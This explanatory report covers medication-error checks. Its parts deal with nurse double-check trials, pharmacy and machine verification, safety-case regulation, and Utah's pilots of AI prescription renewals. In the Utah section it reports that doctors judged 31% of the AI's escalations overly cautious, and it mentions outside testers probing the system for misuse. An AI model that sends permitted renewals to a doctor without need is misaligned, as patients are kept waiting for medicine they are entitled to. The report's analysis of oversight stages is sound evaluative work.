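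### Why pairs miss more than the formula predicts

One explanation is that people try less hard when they know somebody else is doing the same task. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it can be unintentional. In the 2026 trial, early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If 73% is their rate when checking alone, their rate as first checkers was about 58%.

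Two independent checkers who each found 58% of errors would still find 82% together, well above the 67% these nurses achieved. The second checkers therefore seem to have found only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. They may have reduced their effort even more, or deferred to a colleague. ISMP notes that in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some experienced second nurses talked an inexperienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error. The formula does not account for this because it counts an error as caught as soon as either checker notices it.

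Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more. A 10% drop for both checkers would lower the predicted detection rate for all nurses from 89% to 84%. The observed rate was 77.7%, so reduced effort of that size would explain a little under half of the shortfall from 89%.

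Shared blind spots could explain the rest. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each nurse has a 99% chance of finding an obvious error and a 33% chance of finding a subtle one. One nurse will find 66% of the errors overall. Two nurses will find nearly all of the obvious errors but only 55% of the subtle ones, or about 78% overall. That is almost exactly the trial's result, even though neither nurse in this example has reduced her effort or seen the other's answer.

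Correlated errors are those that two checkers tend to make on the same items. Two nurses may both misread a confusing label or not know the same fact about a drug, just as two AI models may share a weakness. Hiding each checker's answer from the other does not prevent these errors. A second checker with different training or a different method may be more useful than one similar to the first.

Cymek's experiments suggest that reduced effort is avoidable. About 60 people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, some alone and some as the first or second member of a pair. Pair members did not reduce their effort, and together they found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for people working alone. The formula predicts 63.7% for two such people. But the pair members were strangers at unconnected computers who never saw each other's results, so neither could persuade or defer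 to the other. Cymek combined their results afterwards. The pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

In a second experiment, Cymek showed second inspectors scripted, highly reliable marks that were presented as a partner's. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, and Cymek found no obvious advantage in hiding the marks. In an earlier study of people doing several tasks at once, effort dropped much more among second inspectors who could see the first one's results. That study is closer to the situation of a nurse called away from her own patients to check a colleague's syringe.

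### Double checks on real wards

Westbrook's team had already studied double checks at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained each step in detail. Nurses did an independent check on 36 of these doses (1.0%), a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none on 231 (6.5%).

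For these doses, double checks were not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could involve several. With only 231 doses in the comparison group, the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Only 36 checks were independent, so we can conclude almost nothing about independent checks from this result.

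Double checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do them for 416. Among the 1,577, the odds of an error were lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95), mainly because there were fewer dose errors. The checks may have prevented errors, since a nurse who asks for help with a particular dose has a reason to want a proper answer. But the difference could also come from which nurses asked, and when. Nurses were more likely to request an optional check when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose carefully. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including multitasking and experience, but they could not adjust for how conscientious a nurse was.

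Selection can also hide a benefit of double checks. If nurses ask for a second check mainly when a dose is difficult, double-checked doses will have more errors than others even if the checks work. Only an experiment that assigns checks at random can separate these effects.

The checks at the Sydney hospital took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Halligan and colleagues cite the study's estimate that this added up to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, not counting time spent looking for a second nurse. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks or did them improperly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some also thought the risk was too low to justify a check.

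A children's hospital in Michigan had tried to enforce double checks through software. When a nurse scanned a drug on the high-risk list, her computer locked until a second nurse signed. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, report that finding the second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32. The interlock required only a signature, so it could not verify that the second nurse had checked anything.

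The hospital returned to single checks in its children's intensive care unit after at least four projects to improve compliance had failed to reduce errors. The error rate for drugs on the list was 1.21% before the change and 0.78% in the following year. A longer evaluation covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months and found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay.

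These results are reassuring, but they do not prove the second nurse was useless. The evaluation relied on staff reports, which miss most errors, and removing the second nurse also removes someone who might report an error. Deaths are too rare, and have too many other causes, to reveal a modest change in medication safety. The hospital also excluded chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and heart patients from its trial of single checks.

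An early comparison found a small benefit from double checks. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is one fewer error for about every 1,160 double-checked medicines, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

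### Which drugs justify a second nurse

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduced errors or harm. They rated only three as good. One of these found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

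ISMP replied that a lack of good evidence does not show that double checks fail. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. ISMP also pointed out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double checks, although some of the differences were not significant. If double checks had no effect, seven unbiased studies would all find fewer errors with them only once in 128 times. But most of these studies were weak, and a shared bias could skew their results in the same direction.

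ISMP recommends double checks only for a few tasks, patients and medicines where a mistake could be catastrophic, not for every high-risk drug. It wants hospitals to consider bar codes, physical barriers and hard stops first. The second nurse should also ask whether the drug and dose make sense for the patient, so that the check can catch errors in the order as well as errors in carrying it out.

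The 2026 trial partly supports this reply. Nurses who did check independently found more errors, so the Sydney result for primed checks should not be used to dismiss independent ones. But early-career nurses gained nothing from checking independently, which undermines the idea that independence is enough. Nurses in the trial also overwhelmingly said independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. The trial may overstate the share of errors nurses catch in practice, because it had more than one opportunity to detect an error for every two doses, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

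Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. This would probably have helped the nurse at UCSF, who had doubts about the order, but not Vaught, who believed she had the right drug. For the few drugs that can kill within minutes, a mandatory check has the advantage of not depending on the first nurse's doubts.

The time a double check takes also matters less for those drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that one dose in 100 contains a serious error before the check, and double checks find 77.7% of such errors instead of 66.3%. A hospital would then stop one more error for every 880 doses, using about 94 hours of a second nurse's time if each check takes 6.4 minutes. That may be a good use of time for a paralysing drug, but not for a vitamin. A hospital would need to measure its own error rate, preferably by observation. It would also need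 to decide who does the checking, because the trial gives little reason to expect a benefit from pairing two new nurses.

Halligan and colleagues note that hospitals also use double checks to prevent theft of controlled drugs, and that nurses can find a colleague's check reassuring. A hospital that drops the checks because they catch few errors may need another way to prevent theft.

### Second checks inside the pharmacy

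Pharmacies have long used a second person to check what the first has picked. At one American teaching hospital, researchers examined 140,755 doses that technicians had filled over seven months and found errors in 5,075 (3.6%). Pharmacists caught 79% of these at the routine check. The errors they missed amounted to about 0.75% of all doses, close to the rate that Poon and colleagues found before bar codes. Almost a quarter of the missed errors could have harmed a patient.

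A trained technician can do the second check instead of a pharmacist. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) compared the two groups at two hospitals in the Los Angeles area. The researchers first measured the accuracy of 29 pharmacists in checking cassettes, the drawers that hold each patient's single doses. They then trained technicians to check cassettes that other technicians had filled, and certified 39 technicians as checkers. The technicians were 99.89% accurate and the pharmacists 99.52%, a statistically significant difference.

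The result is good evidence that trained technicians can do this particular task safely, but it does not mean that technicians are generally better checkers than pharmacists. The technicians had just completed special training, had passed audits requiring at least 99.8% accuracy, and worked under close supervision. Pharmacists might also have improved with the same preparation.

A checker can be more than 99% accurate without finding any errors, because most doses are correct before anyone checks them. If 3.6% of doses contain errors, a checker who approves everything without looking is 96.4% accurate. If 0.5% contain errors, the same checker is 99.5% accurate. A safety case should therefore state the share of errors a checker finds, as well as the share of doses that are correct.

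*Assessment of technology-assisted technician verification of compounded intravenous sterile preparations* (*American Journal of Health-System Pharmacy*, 2024) reports a similar comparison for injections and infusions mixed in the pharmacy. In the first phase, two pharmacists checked each of 4,000 doses. In the second, a trained technician using the technology checked each of another 4,000 before a pharmacist did. Pharmacists were 99.600% accurate and technicians 99.575%, which corresponds to 16 and 17 errors. At the limit of the confidence interval, technicians would be 0.31 percentage points less accurate than pharmacists, or make about 12 more errors in 4,000 doses.

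Both counts depend on what the second checker noticed. If the pharmacist who checked last tended to overlook the same errors as the person before, some would be missing from the results. Planting known errors among the doses, as Westbrook's team did, would avoid this problem.

The technicians' checks also took less time. Comparing a dose with its order is an execution check, so neither study shows that technicians can judge whether the order suits the patient. Having technicians do the comparison could leave pharmacists more time for that judgement.

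## What regulators require makers, hospitals and pharmacies to show

Regulators differ widely in the proof of safety they ask for. Makers of infusion pumps in the United States and of health software in England have to argue that their products are safe, usually in a written safety case. American makers of dispensing cabinets and drug-mixing machines can generally start selling without first sending the regulator any evidence. Wisconsin lets a bar-code machine take over part of the pharmacist's final check once it has passed a test on 2,500 items.

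### Safety cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes a drug or other fluid into a patient at a set rate. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers submit a safety case for each new or modified pump. The agency had reviewed injuries and recalls across the industry and found that the most frequently reported problems included software errors, user mistakes, dead batteries, alarms that did not sound, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Makers sometimes reported the cause as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these cases to faults the makers could have corrected during design.

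Most pumps reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA expects most new pumps to differ technically from the older ones, so a simple comparison is not enough. In the safety case, the maker has to explain who will use the pump and where, and how the design deals with each hazard. FDA wants makers to build the case alongside the device and update it for as long as the pump is in use.

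The guidance is not binding, so a maker may choose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA still listed it as final in September 2026.

FDA's list of possible causes of harm includes users ignoring warnings because the pump displays them so often, and users bypassing dose limits because they do not suit the patient's treatment. FDA therefore treats alert fatigue and workarounds as problems that makers should foresee and design for, whereas the prosecutors in the Vanderbilt case blamed the nurse for failing to heed warnings.

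FDA also recommends tracing every hazardous situation to at least one control, and every control to a test on the finished design. Tracing cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has listed, so the maker should add a "confidence case", a separate argument that its search for hazards was complete. FDA checks the arguments against reports from pumps already in use.

### England's standards for health software

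In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and a linked standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees this work. Organisations that use the software have matching duties. The main working document is the hazard log, which lists each way the software could contribute to harm, what controls the risk, and how much risk remains.

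The current versions of the standards also cover medical devices, so a hazard from FDA's pump guidance can serve as an example. Suppose a doctor orders 2 mg of a drug per hour. The bag contains 5 mg per millilitre, but the nurse tells the pump that it contains 1 mg. The pump calculates that it should deliver 2 millilitres an hour, and the patient receives 10 mg, five times the dose. The pump's screen shows 2 mg per hour throughout, so a limit on the hourly dose would not detect the mistake. The entry might look like this:

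| Part of the entry | Maker's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Pump delivers an overdose while displaying the correct dose | Same |
| Cause | Nurse enters the wrong concentration | Nurse enters the wrong concentration, or the pharmacy labels the bag wrongly |
| Control | Pump reads the concentration from a bar code on the bag | Pharmacy puts a code on every bag, and nurses scan it |
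| Evidence | Tests in which nurses set up pumps with bags of several concentrations | Observation of how often nurses scan and how often labels are wrong |
| Remaining risk | Nurse types the concentration when a code will not scan | A wrong label passes the scan |

The maker's and the hospital's clinical safety officers then each have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Removing the option to type would prevent some overdoses, but it would also delay treatment whenever a label got wet. The maker's argument assumes that the hospital prints usable codes, so the maker has to tell hospitals this. Otherwise, both organisations' logs can look complete even though neither organisation controls the hazard.

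NHS England calls both standards mandatory, but the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 replaced this wording with a duty to comply, which can also cover software suppliers. The old duty still applies to the existing versions, but NHS England expects to use the stronger powers for future ones.

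It held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025. Every group wanted clinical risk management to remain compulsory, and every group found gaps, including the lack of rules for AI. Participants consistently said that compliance checks and enforcement were too weak. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

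Suppliers of digital health products to the NHS complete an assessment form on which they name their clinical safety officer. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the version in use since April 2026 no longer requires the officer to have taken the NHS's own training. This makes the requirement easier for suppliers to meet, but removes an outside check on whether the officer knows how to do the job.

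### Cabinets and mixing machines in the United States

American law divides medical devices into three classes, with class I the lowest risk. Infusion pumps and machines that mix injections are both in class II, but FDA exempted the mixing machines from premarket review in 2001, on the condition that they meet requirements called special controls. FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Systems* (2001) lists these controls. The maker must test the machine under worst-case conditions, prevent one drug from contaminating another, and make sure that alerts go off when a line is blocked or a container is empty.

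One control applies to robots that check doses by weight. Their software must not convert weight into volume unless it has the density of that particular product at that concentration. It must also mark any density a user has entered, since a wrong value would make every later calculation wrong. Makers do not have to show FDA that a machine meets these requirements before it goes on sale, an exemption that FDA's *Product Classification* database still listed in July 2026.

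Dispensing cabinets face even lighter requirements. FDA's records place BD's Pyxis cabinets in a category called "Cabinet, table and tray, anesthesia". Innolitics' *BRY · Cabinet, Table And Tray, Anesthesia* reproduces the regulation, which describes a device for storing anaesthetic equipment and drugs, usually built to prevent static electricity. The regulation puts these devices in class I and exempts them from premarket review. The National Library of Medicine's *DEVICE* entry for one Pyxis model uses a category described as "furniture-like", which fits a modern cabinet's drawers but not the networked computer that controls which drugs a nurse can take.

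Makers of exempt devices must still investigate complaints, analyse hazards and report serious malfunctions. FDA's *Becton, Dickinson, and Company/CareFusion 303, Inc* (2024), a warning letter that followed an inspection of BD's San Diego site, describes failures in all three. The company had 544 open tickets for software defects and had classed 111 of them as capable of severe or catastrophic harm. Inspectors also found no evidence that BD had investigated about 92,083 complaints of delays caused by cabinets that froze, shut down or malfunctioned, or 70 complaints of wrong drugs. The letter does not give the period covered or the number of drugs taken from the cabinets, so these figures cannot be converted into a failure rate.

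Some of the delays happened in emergencies. One cabinet stopped responding during a cardiac arrest, and another did not release lorazepam for a patient having a seizure. A third failed to dispense the anaesthetic propofol during an operation, and the patient woke up. BD's hazard analysis for one of its main cabinets nevertheless failed to account for a complaint about a death that may have resulted from delayed access to medicine. BD replied that it had considered the complaint, but FDA noted that BD had not treated it as a case of delay.

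The letter also describes a failed interlock that allowed some BD cabinets to release a drug without the required validation code. BD corrected the software in September 2023 but did not report the correction to FDA. MedTech Dive reports that the company set aside $28 million to deal with the problems in the letter.

In January 2025 BD began a recall of 193,067 cabinets and consoles because their instructions did not deal adequately with delays. Hospitals kept the machines despite the recall. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Pyxis* (2025) explains that BD sent customers a letter with advice on coping with power, network and hardware failures, and promised stronger instructions. The same letter covered software faults, which FDA tracks as a separate recall. Better instructions can shorten a delay if the ward has a backup supply, but they do not stop a cabinet from freezing.

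Software updates can cause delays too. FDA records a recall in which a patch locked staff out of cabinets with certain versions and settings. It also reports a recall over a fault that could print the wrong bin on restocking labels. Staff could then put a correctly picked drug in the wrong place, much like the loading mistakes that affect dispensing robots.

### Wisconsin's test for a checking machine

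American states decide who may perform a pharmacy's final check, and some accept a measured record of accuracy instead of a written argument. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice* (2020) sets out a rule that took effect in January 2021 for hospitals and similar institutions. A machine that reads bar codes or similar labels may verify a product's drug, strength, form and expiry date in place of a pharmacist. The machine must first check at least 2,500 products with at least 99.8% accuracy, while a pharmacist audits every one. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services had used the same figures in an earlier pilot.

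The threshold allows five mistakes in 2,500 checks. If mistakes are independent, a machine with twice the permitted error rate would make ten on average but still pass about 7% of the time. A machine whose long-run error rate is exactly the permitted one would fail about 38% of the time. A larger sample would separate good machines from bad ones more reliably, but it would mean more work for the pharmacist.

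A bigger weakness is that the test measures overall accuracy, so a machine that approved everything would probably pass if only one product in 1,000 was wrong. The rule does not require pharmacies to plant known errors among the test items.

The machine has to pass the test again after a software upgrade, or after somebody replaces a part responsible for its accuracy or services that part outside the manufacturer's standard recommendations. The rule doesn't define "upgrade", so a pharmacy has to decide whether a small patch counts. It also doesn't require a new test after a fixed period, or when the pharmacy starts buying drugs with different packaging.

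The other conditions do much to limit the harm from a mistake. The product must be in its original package, or a pharmacist must have ensured that its new package is correctly labelled. Somebody authorised to give medicines at the institution must administer it, which leaves another chance to notice a mistake. A pharmacist must still review the order against the patient's record, including allergies, interactions and whether the dose is reasonable. A hospital therefore can't let autoverification release a dose from the machine without a pharmacist's review.

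Wisconsin has a similar arrangement for technicians, called "delegate-check-delegate". A technician who has passed a validation process may check the label and the product, but may not review whether the order suits the patient. In effect, the state lets a machine or a technician check that an order was filled correctly, but only a pharmacist may review the order itself, so the machine would not have caught an overdose like the one at UCSF.

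### Whether safety cases work

Safety cases are long established in other industries, but *Safety Cases*, a research review by Habli and colleagues, found that their effect on safety is largely untested. A fair test would be difficult because regulators usually impose safety cases on a whole industry at once, leaving no comparison group, and because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare.

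*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studied teams that wrote safety cases as part of a British programme called Safer Clinical Systems. People involved saw potential value in the approach but found it very hard to put into practice. Senior managers faced a difficult choice between fixing the risks that a safety case had identified and fixing other urgent problems, some of which had already harmed patients. A manager with money to fix only one problem can reasonably choose one that has already injured someone, but the hospital then has a document showing that it knew about the other hazard and didn't fix it.

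This study was qualitative, so it cannot establish whether fewer patients came to harm. It suggests that a safety case is of limited use to a team without the money or authority to act on it. *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023) favours wider use of safety cases in health care, but it similarly describes the NHS's existing ones for software as narrowly technical and poorly supported by organisations.

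Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the more basic objection that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the main problems she identifies. Writing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, according to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*.

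The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which people produce documents at the expense of real precautions. The Nimrod case shows that a long, formal argument can reassure people without making them any safer. But one bad safety case is not enough to show that the method is worse than the alternatives, since engineers can also fill in a checklist badly.

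Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one makes its authors look for defeaters, and that an outside reviewer then looks for any they missed. This only partly answers the objection, because the authors still choose which defeaters to list and may not think of the most important ones. The reviewer also usually starts by reading a finished argument that the system is safe, which primes the reviewer to accept it.

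A reviewer could reduce this problem by listing the hazards before reading the maker's case, then comparing the two lists. FDA's pump guidance contains the agency's own tables of hazards and causes, which reviewers could use for something like this. Reviewers can also look at evidence that the maker did not select. The inspectors, for example, found the hazard missing from BD's analysis when they looked in the company's own complaint files. That analysis was not a full safety case, but it had the weakness Leveson describes.

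## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Wisconsin leaves the review of orders to pharmacists, but Utah is testing whether AI can make that kind of judgement. Since January 2026, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic has assessed whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions. In the first stage, a doctor approves every renewal. The state plans to loosen this review in steps as the system builds a record, an approach called staged release. The early results are mostly favourable, but they come from a small sample that the company's own doctors reviewed. Even a perfect record in the first stage would not rule out a serious error in about one renewal in 80.

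### From a photo of the label to the pharmacy

State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against doctors for putting their names to the AI's renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure.

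A patient first proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise, it asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore.

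The AI may renew about 190 medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the last professional who can question a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

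### What 250 cases without a serious error can prove

Under the agreement, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes. Doctors then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Some published accounts differ. Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second stage.

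The rule of three, used earlier for UCSF's robot, shows how much these stages can prove. If doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. One serious error would raise that bound to about 1.9%. If doctors find none in all 1,250 cases, the bound is 0.24%, which could still mean up to 24 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one renewal in 500. The 250 cases in the first stage would probably include no such error (the chance is about 61%). The 1,250 cases in the two stages together would probably include at least one (the chance of none is 8%), but in most of those cases the renewal would reach the pharmacy before a doctor looked at it. The first stage is much more likely to reveal a badly flawed system. If the AI made a serious error in one renewal in 20, the chance of seeing none in 250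 cases would be about three in a million.

The monthly samples measure the error rate but do little to stop individual errors. If one renewal in 500 had a serious error, 10,000 renewals would include 20 such errors. A 10% sample would find two on average, and no doctor would review the other 18 unless a patient or pharmacist raised a concern.

These calculations treat cases as independent, but an AI may repeat the same mistake with similar patients, much as a dispensing robot does when somebody loads the wrong tablets. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, some drugs may not come up in the first stage. If ten of the patients take blood thinners and the AI makes no serious errors with them, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. It therefore matters whether the stages apply to each drug class separately. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so reviewing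 250 renewals in each before issue would take at least 2,250 reviews. If the AI made no serious errors, this would lower the upper bound to 1.2% for each class.

A change to the software also weakens the earlier evidence. Wisconsin requires checking machines to pass their test again after an upgrade, but Doctronic's review stages do not restart when the AI changes. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool without the scrutiny the tool first received.

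### The first five months of results

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, so data from the pilot are more relevant.

The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

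The second review could only raise the agreement figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had reviewed those too and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% is the better figure to use, although it does not mean that the AI was wrong in the other 9%. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are fairly typical of a doctor's, but typical decisions can still be wrong if doctors share a bad habit.

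Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and they have a reason to want the pilot to succeed. They also knew that the AI had recommended renewal, so their check was primed and open to automation bias. And they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, for example, the doctor might not know about it either and approve the renewal.

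The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor because of complications or a need for new tests, among other reasons. Doctors agreed with 69% of these escalations and thought the other 31%, about nine of every 100 requests, were overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would get some patients their medicine sooner, but the existing agreement figures would not cover the extra approvals.

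About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the reported disagreements between the AI and its doctors as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". But a doctor was approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. That evidence also depends on people noticing and reporting harm. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either.

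Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevented the AI from supplying controlled drugs. This is somewhat reassuring, but a service open to the public also has to withstand atypical users, such as people who try to misuse it.

### The medical board's call for suspension

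In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting, side effects or interactions may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

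The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI had to assess side effects, interactions and effectiveness before each renewal. They saw no need to suspend a pilot in which a doctor still approved every prescription. They also promised not to begin the second stage until the first had shown consistent safety, and invited the board to review the data.

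The doctor's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it does not resolve the board's concern about the later ones. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next. Without a minimum, a promise of "consistent safety" is hard to test. The board's argument also has a weakness, because doctors do not always make the careful reassessment it describes. The state later pointed out that covering doctors often approve refill requests from a queue with little review of each patient's recent tests or condition. The AI may ask more questions than a hurried doctor would, and a fair comparison would measure how many errors each makes.

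It is also unclear who would be responsible if a renewal harmed a patient. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and the cap for renewals under the pilot.

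### Whether the AI should see health records

The proposal was part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which mainly concerned whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' health records from their usual doctors. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy supplied a drug last month, but a health record may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses and notes from a recent visit at which a doctor stopped the drug. After that visit, the old prescription can still look active in the dispensing data, so the AI could renew a drug the patient should no longer be taking.

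The state considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the health record or arrange a free telehealth appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these, or leave the rules unchanged. It recommended encouraging patients and having Doctronic record the reason when one declined. A requirement would exclude some of the people the service might help most, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. According to the memorandum, pharmacists in most states can already supply some emergency refills from dispensing history alone.

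The state acknowledged the limits of that comparison. A local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, but the AI can only converse with her by text. Records also matter most in treating long-term conditions, which the pilot covers.

It argues less convincingly that the permitted list already excludes the drugs for which a health record would matter most. The list includes statins and the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum itself gives both as examples of drugs for which blood tests are relevant. Doctronic's doctors also wanted more information in 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, and a record could have supplied some of it.

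The state proposed stricter rules for some riskier drugs. Doctronic would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the drugs it renews. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent changes in medication and planned procedures, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement could work as an interlock, because software can block a renewal until the results are on file, whatever the AI recommends. Requiring records only for riskier drugs would protect the patients who need it most without excluding everyone who has no regular doctor.

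### Pilots for psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah signed an agreement with a second company, Legion Health, in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion Health's AI may renew certain psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled drugs. It must refer patients to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

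To pass Legion's review stages, the AI must have doctors agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate would pass about 44% of the time, and one with a 4% rate about 3% of the time, so the test is fairly strict. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail it.

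But a threshold this high may be unrealistic if doctors agree with one another only about as often as they agree with Doctronic's AI. It could also encourage reviewers who work for the company to approve borderline cases. A better test would set a lower threshold for agreement and a much stricter one for serious errors, and it would have independent doctors decide which disagreements are serious.

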